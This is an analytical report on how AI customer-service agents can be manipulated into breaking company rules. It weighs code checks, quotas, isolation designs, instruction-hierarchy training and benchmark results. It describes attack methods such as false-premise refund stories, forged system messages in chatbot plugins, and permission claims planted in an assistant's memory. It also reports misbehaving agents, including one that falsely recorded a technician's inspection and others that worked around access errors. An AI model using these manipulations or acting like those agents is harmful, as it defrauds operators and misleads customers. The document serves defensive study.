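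The airline's software ties a tool's rights to the user by recording who has logged in and attaching that customer's number to every tool call. The model supplies only the booking number and cannot change the customer number. If the booking belongs to someone else, the look-up returns an error. Tenable's travel agent had no such restriction and disclosed the card details in three different bookings.

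Citadelo (2026), a security-testing company, gives the example of a tool that summarises a user's email and so needs permission to read that user's messages. If the tool can also send messages, an attacker who plants an instruction in an email may be able to use it to write to other people. If it also runs under its own account instead of the user's, the attacker may be able to write as anyone. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs that an agent's credentials should expire quickly and be easy to revoke.

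These measures depend on knowing who the user is. They would not have stopped De Ceukelaire, who got some support agents to accept a forged address. They also do not stop a passenger who logs in to their own account and lies about an illness, because the booking is the passenger's own.

Human approval could stop some of those false claims, but reviews cost money and can reject genuine claims. Suppose the airline also receives 700 genuine illness claims a month, so its agent proposes 880 payments in all, 180 of them for false claims. Having an employee review every payment at $10 each costs $8,800. If the review catches half the false claims, the airline avoids $18,000 in payments and saves $9,200 after the cost of review. But if the employee also wrongly rejects 5 percent of the genuine claims, 35 sick passengers lose a total of $7,000 that the airline owes them.

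A spending cap would do little here. The 880 payments come to $176,000, so the airline has to set its monthly cap above that, perhaps at $200,000, and a steady $36,000 of fraud would never trigger it. A cap is more useful against a sudden rush, such as in the days after somebody publishes a wording that works. It would limit the extra loss to $24,000, though genuine claims would have to wait once it was reached. A limit of one illness refund per customer per year would target repeated fraud more precisely.

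Quotas limit how many requests a user can make. If the airline allowed each customer two attempts at a refund instead of ten, the expected loss in the prompt-only design would fall from about $80,000 to $19,500. OWASP recommends quotas on the number of requests from a single source, mainly to control computing costs. But Invicti (2026), another security vendor, reports that OWASP no longer considers counting requests enough, because an attacker can make one request very expensive. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that a single request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. Cohen recommends a budget for each user and session, with limits on the agent's steps and tool calls.

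A restaurant can't reliably enforce per-user quotas on a chatbot that requires no login, but it can still cap its total spending. Freeloaders might then use up the day's budget and leave paying customers without a chatbot.

Larry Maccherone, who founded the software company Lumenize, agrees with OWASP's advice in principle but fears that companies will respond by adding one approval step after another. An agent behaves in new ways each time it runs, so nobody can review its behaviour in advance as they would an ordinary program's. Maccherone would rather companies detect failures quickly and adapt the system to stop them recurring. His objection is weaker for refunds, because a fare check examines only the payment the agent finally requests and does not have to predict what the agent will do. The objection is stronger for work in which every step is permissible and only the combination does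 harm.

### Chatbots that let visitors rewrite the conversation

Some applications lack an even more basic check. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), a study by researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examines plugins, which are ready-made chatbots that website owners can install. In eight of them, used by 8,000 websites, the visitor's browser sends the entire conversation back to the chatbot with every new message, and the plugin does not check that this history is genuine.

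Visitors control their own browsers, so they can change the conversation history before the browser sends it, for example by inserting a reply that the chatbot never gave. In seven of the eight plugins, they can also add system messages, which the model treats as instructions alongside the operator's real ones. The website's owner would see no sign of this, because the plugins' records leave out every system message, real or forged, and include the chatbot's original opening messages even when the attacker has removed or replaced them.

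On an airline's website, a customer could use this flaw to add a system message that waives the refund rule. A model that followed the authority order perfectly would obey, because the software has labelled the forged message as the operator's instruction. This is the clearest evidence for blaming the application, since the model may have done exactly what it should. The plugin's maker could fix the flaw by storing the conversation on a server and accepting only the visitor's newest message, but visitors could still argue with the chatbot in their own messages.

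European law may treat a flaw in a plugin differently from a badly designed agent. Constantin notes that the Cyber Resilience Act governs products, not how a company deploys an agent. A plugin sold to thousands of websites looks more like a product than an airline's decision to give its own agent an unrestricted refund tool. Since 11 September 2026, the act has given manufacturers 24 hours to report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting.

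### Designs that isolate untrusted text

Engineers have also tried to build agents that hostile text cannot redirect. David C cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach. Their design, CaMeL (2025), divides the work between two models. One writes a short program to carry out the user's request. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails, and extracts the details the program needs, but it cannot call tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each detail came from and checks it against a security policy before any tool acts.

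Suppose a passenger asks a personal assistant to find the hotel's address in an email and add it to a calendar. The program has a step for reading the email and another for updating the calendar. If a fraudster has hidden an instruction in the email to cancel the passenger's flight, the flight is not cancelled, because the program was complete before either model processed the email and has no step for cancelling flights. However, the fraudster can still put a false hotel address in the email.

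CaMeL treats the user as trusted, since the program comes from the user's request. This suits a personal assistant better than a support desk, where the user may be the attacker. If a dishonest passenger asks the airline for a refund, the first model may write a program that pays one. The security policy could stop the payment by checking the fare, but that protection would come from a check the airline could have put in its refund tool. The isolation is still useful when a stranger has tampered with a file that an honest passenger uploads.

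The airline could instead treat the customer's message as untrusted. In a later paper, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several designs for agents, including one in which the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions. The airline's model might match a customer's message to "check whether this booking is refundable", and ordinary code would run the check. A persuasive customer could at most get the model to choose the wrong action from the list. The agent would be little more than a menu that accepts ordinary language, and it could not handle an unusual problem that the listed actions didn't cover.

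### Decisions that code cannot make

Companies often use a language model because they want to handle requests that a fixed menu of options can't. If an airline tells its agent to be flexible with passengers who have had a bad experience, code can't determine who deserves it, but it can limit the cost. If the agent can give each customer only one $50 voucher a year, 1,000 manipulative customers can take at most $50,000 a year. Whether the vouchers go to the passengers who had the worst trips still depends on the model.

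For the illness claims, the airline could require a doctor to confirm each certificate, abolish the exception or keep paying some false claims. All three options have drawbacks, and an airline with only human staff would face the same choice. Since no check was available, it is hard to describe the problem as a missing check.

Off-purpose use is also difficult to prevent with permissions, because a chatbot that writes a computer program for a stranger uses the same ability it uses to answer customers and doesn't call a tool. Quotas and caps limit the bill, but they don't stop the chatbot from writing a rude poem about its owner, which costs almost nothing to produce.

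The checks also don't stop the agent from making false promises. An airline's refund tool may reject a payment while the agent tells the passenger that the money is on its way. The airline has kept its $200 but misinformed a customer, and the *Moffatt* decision shows that a company may have to pay when an honest customer relies on such a statement. The airline could have its software write every message about refunds from the tool's actual result. To do that reliably, it would have to recognise every message that amounts to a promise, even those that don't use the word "refund".

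## Whether methods that defeat safety training also defeat business rules

The estimate of the airline's losses from keeping a refund rule only in the prompt was based on an assumed success rate of 5 percent per attempt. Researchers have measured such rates in simulated airlines, shops and banks, and some have compared jailbreaks with plain requests and ordinary lies. If jailbreaks worked as well against refund rules as against safety training, an operator could choose a model by its published resistance to jailbreaks.

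### An airline and a shop in 2025

Nakash and colleagues made a direct comparison in June 2025. They told an agent to satisfy the customer whatever the policy said, gave it the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, and noted which forbidden actions it took. After checking the results by hand, they kept 20 cases in which the customer wanted something the policy ruled out. A model then played the customer in conversations of up to 30 turns. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action, not if it merely promised to.

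Each method was tried four times on every case, for 80 runs per method. In the main comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the customer and the agent.

| Method | What the customer did | Successful runs | Cases with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do Anything Now" (DAN) | Asked the agent to play a character with no rules | 35.0% | 10 of 20 |
| Ordinary customer | Asked, with no strategy | 42.5% | 12 of 20 |
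| Direct injection | Announced that the old policy was cancelled | 47.5% | 14 of 20 |
| Insistence | Repeated the request and stressed its urgency | 47.5% | 13 of 20 |
| Emotional pressure | Showed distress or took offence | 50.0% | 13 of 20 |
| Planned attack | Studied the policy and built a false premise around it | 70.0% | 17 of 20 |

The baseline is 42.5 percent, the rate at which the agent broke the policy for an ordinary customer who wasn't trying to trick it. With 80 independent runs per method, a gap of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that DAN did worse than simply asking, or that injection, insistence or emotional pressure did better. The planned attack succeeded more often than every other method, by at least 20 points.

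The runs were less informative than 80 independent ones, because they repeated the same 20 cases at settings meant to keep a model's answers stable. The published success rates for one, two, three and four tries imply that the planned attack succeeded all four times in 11 cases and never in three, while the ordinary customer succeeded all four times in four cases and never in eight. If each case counts as one observation, the planned attack still leads the ordinary customer by 27.5 points, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 53. On the same basis, its lead over emotional pressure could be due to chance. Comparing the methods case by case would probably be more precise, since every method was tested on the same cases.

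The planned attack also did better on average when tested with other models. Nakash and colleagues paired five attacking models with five target models, and the planned attack succeeded in 61.1 percent of runs on average, compared with 46.7 percent for the ordinary customer.

In one case, a customer whose wife had just died wanted to move a flight booked on a basic economy ticket, which the policy did not allow anyone to change. The agent refused the ordinary customer, who asked for sympathy. The planned attacker told the agent to assume that the fare allowed changes. Although the agent had already looked up the booking, it replied that the ticket was not basic economy and moved the flight.

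The false premise seems to have contributed most to the attack's success. When the researchers removed the part of the attacker that generated it, the success rate fell from 70.0 to 46.6 percent, close to the ordinary customer's rate. Removing the part that picked out the relevant policy passages reduced the rate to 55.0 percent. Removing the advice on what to leave unsaid made almost no difference.

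DAN's poor result is weaker evidence about jailbreaks in general, because the prompt was already old and OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4o to resist it. Nakash and colleagues did not check whether DAN could still get harmful answers from GPT-4o. If it couldn't, its failure against the airline's refund rules shows only that an obsolete jailbreak does not work against them.

The same attacks succeeded much less often in the simulated shop. The planned attack worked on GPT-4o in 2.5 percent of runs, or three out of 120, and an ordinary customer never succeeded against it. Against other models, with GPT-4o as the attacker, the planned attack's success rate ranged from 15.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 31.7 percent for Qwen2.5.

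For the 30 shop cases, the researchers added a rule that the agent must verify a customer's secret token before any sensitive change, because most of the shop's original requests were legitimate. They also gave the agent a verification tool that always reported failure, and counted an attack as successful if the agent changed the order anyway. The agent only had to apply one rule to a tool result, whereas in the airline cases it often had to combine the fare, the insurance and the customer's reason before it could decide.

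Nothing in the shop's code blocked the change, so GPT-4o was obeying a written instruction in all but two of the 30 cases. Nakash and colleagues stress that agents sometimes fail to follow even a rule this simple, but the contrast with the airline suggests that a model is much harder to talk out of a clear rule with a definite result to check. The two sets of cases differ in too many other ways for the comparison to measure that effect.

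### Promises without tools

Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested a wider range of businesses in December 2025, with ten attack scripts for each of ten kinds of customer service. The scripts fell into five families, most of them familiar from jailbreak research. Five models each replied once to every script. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also scored each reply from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success.

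| Compared by | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek v3.2 26.5%, GPT-5 22.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 14.0%, GPT-4o 8.5%, Claude Opus 4.1 6.5% |
| Service | Airline about 56%, hotel about 28%; bank, car dealer and electronics shop about 13 to 17%; housing, healthcare and second-hand marketplace about 2 to 6% |
| Technique | Splitting the request into pieces 26.2%, adding nonsense text or a link 19.3%, role-play 12.3%, disguising the request 12.3%, telling the model to forget its rules 10.2% |

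The rates for models and techniques are adjusted for the mix of services and for differences between the judges. Both judges rank the techniques in nearly the same order.

These rates measure how often the models agreed to a request. The models had no tools, and a reply scored 4 if it agreed to the request while admitting that it lacked the access to carry it out. The rates also cover only the first reply, so they leave out what a customer might achieve by arguing.

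The airline's high rate is hard to interpret. Its system prompt told the model to be agreeable and to follow "all airline policies", without stating any. A model that agreed to waive a fare difference may not have been given a specific rule against it. Zhang also did not test a plain version of each request, so the results can rank the techniques but cannot show whether any of them worked better than a plain request.

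GPT-4o's compliance depended heavily on how the request was made. It agreed to only 8.5 percent of these requests, many of which were blunt demands such as waiving every fee for a group. In the tests by Nakash and colleagues, it carried out 42.5 percent of the forbidden requests from ordinary customers who gave believable reasons.

Different requests in the scripts may also explain the differences between services. Several healthcare scripts were attempts to obtain patients' private records, which a model might refuse to disclose in any application, whereas a fare waiver harms only the airline. This would fit the idea that safety training protects some business rules by coincidence. Zhang's test cannot separate that explanation from the others because it used ten scripts per service and a different system prompt for each.

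### A shop in 2026

The best evidence on newer models comes from *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a shop with 33 tools and a written policy. It used 17 attacks, such as getting a refund sent to an unapproved address, and nine versions of each with different names and orders. The policy explicitly prohibited what each attacker wanted. Unlike the attacker in the 2025 airline test, these attackers could not read the policy and had to discover its limits in conversation.

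The researchers compared their attack with plain requests and with three published jailbreak methods, which they adapted to the shop. They used the same goals and facts for each method. The table gives averages for six models available by the summer of 2026.

| Method | Failure rate | Customer messages per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain asking | 20.5% | 4.5 |
| Jailbreak: a logical argument for the request | 21.0% | 4.1 |
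| Jailbreak: starting harmlessly and escalating | 20.3% | 5.2 |
| Jailbreak: winning small commitments first | 25.2% | 6.5 |
| A story fitted to the case, with changing tactics | 39.3% | 8.7 |
| The same, after an unrelated honest errand | 56.3% | 11.3 |

Two of the three jailbreak methods did no better than plain asking, and the third did only slightly better. The fitted stories raised the failure rate by 18.8 percentage points over plain asking, with a 95 percent interval from 7.0 to 32.2. They beat the best jailbreak method by 14.1 points, but the interval for that difference just includes zero. Since the test has only 17 distinct attacks, it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak methods.

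The failure rate also counts conversations in which the agent refused a permitted request. After an attack failed, the customer asked for something the policy allowed, such as a refund to a gift card already on the account. Of the 39.3 percent for the fitted stories, 17.3 points came from forbidden calls or other unauthorised changes, and 22.0 came from agents that did not complete the permitted request. Both kinds of failure harm the shop, but only the first gives an attacker what they wanted. The comparison with jailbreaks uses the combined rate, so it does not show how much of the stories' lead came from forbidden actions.

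On forbidden and unauthorised actions alone, Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 6.0 percent of conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.4 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 13.4 percent. The three models with downloadable weights failed in about 24 percent. A shop with many dishonest customers would notice even the lowest of these rates.

In one conversation, a customer reported a torn sofa to an agent running on Mistral Large 3. The agent explained that a technician had to inspect the damage before the shop could collect the sofa and send another. The customer then accepted a replacement without collection, as if the agent had offered it. The agent shipped the replacement and recorded that a technician had declared the sofa a total loss, though no technician had seen it. The customer had learned what to skip from the agent's own explanation, without inventing any authority or overriding any instruction.

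Claude Opus 4.8 handled a different attack better. A customer who wanted a gift converted to store credit at a new email address tried eight approaches over 15 messages, including falsely claiming that a supervisor had approved the request. The agent checked the account, found no approval and refused each time. It then completed the permitted refund.

Even long attacks failed to get around some rules. No model wrongly accepted a return of a final-sale item. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash also refused every return after the deadline, although the three weaker models failed on 89 to 100 percent of those cases. The purchase date is enough to decide such a case, much as the failed token check was in the 2025 shop. The models did worse when a request depended on an approved destination for a refund or on the condition of an item.

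The most surprising result is that agents failed more often when the attacker made a legitimate request first. For example, a customer might ask the agent to name an authorised person to collect an order, then start an unrelated attack in the same conversation. Starting with a legitimate request raised the average failure rate by another 17.0 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 29.8. Longer conversations alone did not have this effect. Hashemi Rad and colleagues conclude that the legitimate request builds trust, though they measured the agents' behaviour and not the reason for it.

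### Fraud that looks like banking

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) compared different kinds of attack on a simulated bank whose agent had 17 tools and a library of 698 policy documents. Four models each faced 107 attacks once and handled between 49.5 and 64.5 percent of them safely.

The agents resisted prompt injection fairly well. Across the four models, they passed 27 of 36 tests in which a record or message contained text written to look like an instruction, and 27 of 36 tests of false authority, urgency and similar pressure. But they passed only 5 of 36 tests involving money mules, people who move stolen money for others through their own accounts. A money mule's request may look like an ordinary transfer by a verified customer, suspicious only because of something the customer said earlier.

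The numbers are preliminary. Each model faced the same nine attacks of each kind, and a small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, judged the transcripts. To pass, an agent often had to recognise the fraud and give the right reason for escalating the case to a human, so some failures may not have involved a forbidden transfer. The gap between 27 and 5 is still large enough to suggest that an agent that is good at spotting manipulation can miss improper transactions.

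### Rules that fail without an attack

Tests of an attack can mislead if nobody measures what happens without it, as the airline's 42.5 percent showed. Smaller models still have high baseline violation rates. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examined customer-service conversations from a later version of *τ-bench* and found at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 runs with GLM-4.7-Flash and in 151 of 163 with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

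Better models seem to have improved on this. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues gave their agents about 200 legitimate requests each, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash never called a tool that was forbidden for the task. The other three models did so in 4 to 7 percent of cases. These figures count only calls to forbidden tools, so they are not directly comparable with a count of every violation of a long policy.

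Many business rules concern what a chatbot may say, and researchers have tested these separately. In *COMPASS*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 5,920 questions for chatbots in eight industries, where each chatbot had a list of what its organisation allowed and prohibited. Seven models handled more than 95 percent of the legitimate requests correctly, but they refused only 13 to 40 percent of the questions designed to get around a prohibition.

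An operator who tests only whether a chatbot answers the questions it should answer would therefore get a misleadingly reassuring result. The study measured answers rather than actions, and its low refusal rates apply to deliberately difficult questions, so they do not predict how often an ordinary customer would lead a shop's chatbot off topic.

Ordinary customers may also defeat a business rule without meaning to, for example when a passenger asks about a refund and a medical condition in the same message. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) reports an audit of 1,000 cases from chatbots already in use. In it, 47.6 percent of the questions involved more than one company policy, and the chatbots were about three times as likely to err on those as on the others.

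### Criminals who claimed permission

Evidence from outside customer service suggests that lies like those in the refund cases also work against safety training. Security researchers at Cisco's Talos group collected chat logs and working files that criminals and other hackers had accidentally exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported their findings on 4 August.

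Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that users mostly got the model to comply by simply claiming permission, and that the logs contained no sophisticated encoding. Users said they owned the equipment they wanted to attack, or that the work was part of a bug bounty. Some divided a harmful job into small tasks, and one saved a general claim of permission in the assistant's memory so that it would apply to every later session.

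In one set of logs, a man wanted to send mass emails about an "account update" to people who had never opened an account. The assistant objected that this was close to phishing. When he claimed that the addresses came from about 50 million past users of his own site, the assistant withdrew its objection and even suggested an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted his story.

The assistants did not always comply. One asked for proof of authorisation before it would test a company's systems. Another built the basic version of an attack tool and only then began to object repeatedly. When one user's assistant refused, the user switched to a model without safety training.

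The logs show that people seeking harmful help often didn't need an elaborate jailbreak. The logs can't be used to calculate a success rate, because Talos saw only users who had left their files exposed and does not report how many requests the models refused. These users were also working with coding assistants rather than company chatbots.

### When permission depends on the facts

An airline's chatbot may not give anyone a bomb design, whatever their reason. Attacking a computer can be legitimate, because the owner may hire someone to do it as a test. A model trained to help with legitimate security work has to decide whether a request is legitimate, usually with only the user's word to go on. The airline's agent has the same problem when a passenger claims to have been ill. In both cases, a false claim works by making the request appear to meet the condition for approval.

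This explains why false facts carry over between the two settings better than disguises do. A cipher or a fictional character can help hide the harmful nature of a request, but discussing refunds is already the agent's job, so disguising a refund request gives the agent no new reason to pay. That fits the weak results for DAN and for two of the three jailbreak methods in the simulated shop. Zhang found that splitting a request into pieces worked better than other techniques, but the study had no plain request for comparison, so this is not good evidence against the explanation.

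Persistence may also help attackers defeat business rules. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Cisco attacked 15 commercial models and succeeded between 2.2 and 64.9 percent of the time with a single message, depending on the model. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the range was 7.9 to 88.3 percent. The fitted stories in the simulated shop also relied on changing tactics after a refusal. But the jailbreak that escalated gradually took more messages than plain asking and did no better, so extra messages probably help only if the attacker learns something from them.

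Forged authority is the most likely exception to the poor record of jailbreaks and injections against business rules, because it targets the ranking of instructions that gives the operator's rules their authority. The evidence is mixed. In a 2025 test, announcing that the airline's policy had been cancelled gave no clear benefit. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a claim that a supervisor had approved the request pushed an airline agent towards forbidden changes, as did a forged approval hidden in a tool's result. Ye and colleagues used forged reasoning against both safety rules and agents. It might also work on a refund rule, but they did not test that.

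A harmless-looking request also helps the attacker because it contains no dangerous subject for the model to recognise. When Pai and Xian needed a model to play a dishonest caller, they avoided heavily safety-trained models such as Claude Fable 5, which often refused the role. Those models had to be told that the caller was a fraudster, which a real fraudster would leave out of a request.

A request that looks harmless is not enough to get an agent to break a rule when the rule is clear and the agent has the relevant fact. In the simulated shop, the three strongest models refused a late return every time, even though it looks as innocent as any other refund request. Agents fail mostly on rules that require them to judge the customer's story, or that depend on a step they only assume someone has completed.

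None of these studies tested the same attack on the same agent with both a harmful request and a request for a forbidden refund. A researcher could do so by writing four versions of each conversation, making each request with and without the jailbreak. If the jailbreak raised the success rate for the harmful request but not for the refund, that would be direct evidence that safety training and business rules fail in different ways. The jailbreak would have to still work on the model, which DAN may not have done.

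## Whether training and filters can make a model keep a company's rules

In the simulated shop, the three strongest models refused every late return, while the three weaker ones failed nearly every time. If models keep improving, an airline might eventually be able to rely on the system prompt to enforce its refund rule. Others doubt that training will ever make this safe. Damianakis and Psounis write that the field now broadly agrees prompt injection can be contained but not solved. They add that OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have said so publicly since late 2025.

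The two positions are closer than they sound, because an airline can tolerate a rare failure that costs $200. They disagree about how rare failures can become when attackers keep trying, and whether training can fix the remaining ones.

### Training against an attacker that adapts

Two years after Wallace and colleagues trained a model to rank its instructions, another OpenAI team tried a different method. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) explain in *IH-Challenge* why this kind of training is difficult. A model can fail because the task is too hard for it, even if it ranked the instructions correctly. If another model grades the answers, the model in training may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. The model in training can also score well by refusing anything that looks suspicious.

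They therefore chose easy tasks that a short program can grade. Each task starts with a higher-ranked rule, such as including the word "kiwi" in the answer, keeping a PIN secret or avoiding any mention of competitors. The task leaves a gap for a lower-ranked message, which an attacking model with no safety training writes. The attacker tries a message on the model in training, learns whether the model broke the rule, and revises the message until its attempts run out. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and the training reinforces the answers that kept the rule. As the model improves, the attacker has to find better attacks.

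Some of the tasks teach the model not to refuse too much. They contain requests that look forbidden but aren't, such as a request for a password that the system prompt describes as not confidential. The model fails these tasks if it refuses.

Guo and colleagues define the authority order as a shrinking set of acceptable replies. B₀ contains every possible reply, and Cᵢ contains the replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, starting from the top. At each step,

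Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

In the airline's case, the operator's rule excludes every reply that grants a refund on the cheapest fares. A customer who asks for an answer in Spanish narrows the remaining replies to those in Spanish. Demanding a refund on one of those fares has no effect, because the rule has already excluded the replies that would grant it. But the ranking can't show whether a passenger who claims a refund for illness was really ill.

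The team trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, this way. Across 16 tests, the average share of answers that followed the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. In conflicts between the operator and the user, which matter most to an airline, it rose from 83 to 95 percent. Many of these tests differed from the training tasks and needed a model to grade them, so the improvement extended beyond a few simple exercises.

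The model's scores in science and mathematics hardly changed, but its ordinary conversation became slightly worse. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66 percent of the time, down from 71 percent, and its score on a measure of user preferences fell from 46 to 40 percent. A company that uses the model to talk to customers might notice this.

Resistance to prompt injection rose from 44 to 100 percent on OpenAI's internal set of attacks, but only from 88 to 91 percent on the public test CyberSecEval 2. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the internal attacks were fixed in advance.

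A program can tell from the model's answer whether it kept the training rules, but many business rules can't be checked this way. If an airline's rule can be, the airline can run such a program itself. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a newer method with a similar restriction. It trains on pairs of conflicting text-processing instructions, with answers produced by running each instruction as a Python program. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the benefits extend beyond rules that a program can check, but they tested conflicts between instructions, not customers' false stories.

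### What developers measure before release

A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safety that its developer publishes with the model. The cards for 2026 models contain many results on jailbreaks and hidden instructions but much less about ordinary business rules.

The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover biology, violence and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists jailbreak robustness among the safeguards in OpenAI's assessment of severe risks for the newer GPT-6.2, alongside biological and cyber threats. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may still grant a refund that an airline's rules forbid.

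Independent jailbreak tests have a similar focus. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with downloadable weights on eleven kinds of harmful content, using single messages and no tools. Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08 to 18.65 percent. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have learned to refuse anything resembling a jailbreak, which would also make them refuse some harmless messages.

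Another test of GPT-6 Astra is closer to the airline's problem. OpenAI ran automated attacks that imitated a user trying to override "higher-priority system or developer instructions", and the model resisted 99.99 percent of the time. OpenAI doesn't describe the instructions further, so an operator can't tell whether they included anything like a refund rule. The score also doesn't measure how the model treats a customer who accepts the rule but lies about the facts.

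Against instructions hidden in outside material, resistance rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent per query. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a lower figure, 97.13 percent, for Sol, another model in the same family. The difference grows with repeated attempts. If every attempt were independent and had the average chance of success, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed at least once about 3 percent of the time against Astra and 35 percent of the time against Sol. A company that switches between models in the same family may therefore take on much more risk, even if their per-query scores are close.

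Other tests in the GPT-6 Astra card measure actions. The table gives failure rates, so lower is better.

| What went wrong | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction worked at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| An unauthorised transaction, without a written confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| An unauthorised transaction, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| An attempt to get around a barrier, such as an access error | 64% | 19% |

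The first row comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, and the others from OpenAI. The confirmation policy is the closest of these to a business rule. It tells the agent in writing when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. Adding it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths, so a written rule can have a large effect. Astra made far fewer of these mistakes even without the policy, which supports the view that better models will reduce the problem. However, the tests caused mistakes through vague instructions and confusing permissions, which is different from a dishonest customer deliberately trying to cause one.

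The last row matters even to an airline that checks refunds in code. When the refund tool returns an error, an agent that keeps looking for another way to help might offer a voucher the airline never meant to give. OpenAI notes that this test mostly used low-stakes situations, without the extra safeguards it adds to its products.

Newer models don't improve on every measure. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection. Anthropic found that the next version, Mythos 5.1, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service. An operator that changes models therefore has to test its own rules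 again, even if the new model is better overall.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

A developer can test a defence with a fixed list of known attacks, but real attackers can change their approach when an attack fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could do this. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some filtered its inputs or outputs, and some used a secret test to detect tampering. In most of the original evaluations, almost no attacks had succeeded.

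Nasr and colleagues tested defences against automated attacks that learned from each failure and against more than 500 people in a competition. Most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time. Three of the four filters let through more than 90 percent of the automated attacks, and the fourth let through 71 percent. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

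Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could hold at all, not how much effort it took to break. Their attackers had plenty of computing power, and the automated attacks on filters could use the filter's confidence score to improve the next attempt. A customer may have neither advantage, and someone who wants a $200 refund is unlikely to run such an attack. But the human participants succeeded with limited information, and a customer can copy wording that somebody else has found.

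The 12 defences were also aimed at harmful answers and hidden instructions, not false claims about insurance. The results are a reason to distrust high scores from fixed tests, but they don't show how often defences would fail in refund cases.

Nasr and colleagues think training is more promising when the attacks improve during it. In earlier work on image recognition, only this kind of training gave meaningful protection. Guo and colleagues used the approach for instruction ranking, and Milad Nasr and Kai Xiao worked on both projects. Guo's team also tested the result by paying 127 remote workers, who could adapt their methods, to attack it. Workers who broke a particular rule shared a bonus, usually $510.

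| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which the worker succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| The same model after training | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| The trained model with an output monitor | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Training cut the workers' success rate by about two-thirds, even though they tried harder against the trained model. This is the best evidence that training can help against people who adapt. But the workers attacked the same types of task that the model had trained on. They also came from various fields, so a team of security specialists might have succeeded more often. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack the trained model, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing.

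The output monitor was a second copy of the model that read the conversation and judged whether the answer followed the authority order. It seems to have helped, but the evidence is weaker. With about 265 tasks for each version, the difference between 11.7 and 7.1 percent could just about be due to chance, even if the tasks were independent. Workers also made fewer attempts with the monitor present. The monitor did slow the automated attacker.

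In the earlier estimate of the airline's losses, with ten attempts per customer, cutting the success rate from 5 to 0.4 percent per attempt would reduce the monthly loss from about $80,000 to about $7,900. Nobody has shown that the lower rate applies to refunds, and the loss would still be well above the $200 expected with a fare check in code. But a reduction of that size would be valuable for rules that code can't check.

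### Keeping a chatbot to its subject

An operator can also try to make the model refuse everything outside its assigned subject, mainly to stop strangers from using a support bot as a free coding assistant.

One way to make a model keep a company's rules is to fine-tune it. The operator writes helpful answers to questions customers are likely to ask and polite refusals to questions on other subjects, then trains the model on both. Questions near the boundary between the two make the most useful examples. For example, a passenger who asks whether insulin will keep on a long flight is asking about both medicine and travel, and an airline bot should probably give at least the airline's rules on carrying it.

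The alternative is a classifier, a separate model that reads each message first and estimates how likely it is to be on topic. Software blocks any message that scores below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold stops more coding questions but also more legitimate ones. Even people may disagree about what is on topic, as they did when Amazon's Rufus compared two processors.

*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the practical demands of such defences. An operator has to repeat fine-tuning for each new model, which takes good data and expertise, but fine-tuning adds little to the cost of each answer. Defences that avoid fine-tuning often need extra model calls for each message, which makes replies slower and more expensive.

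Choi and colleagues tested models that had written limits but no special training or separate classifier. The models failed to catch 60 to 87 percent of the questions designed to get around a prohibition.

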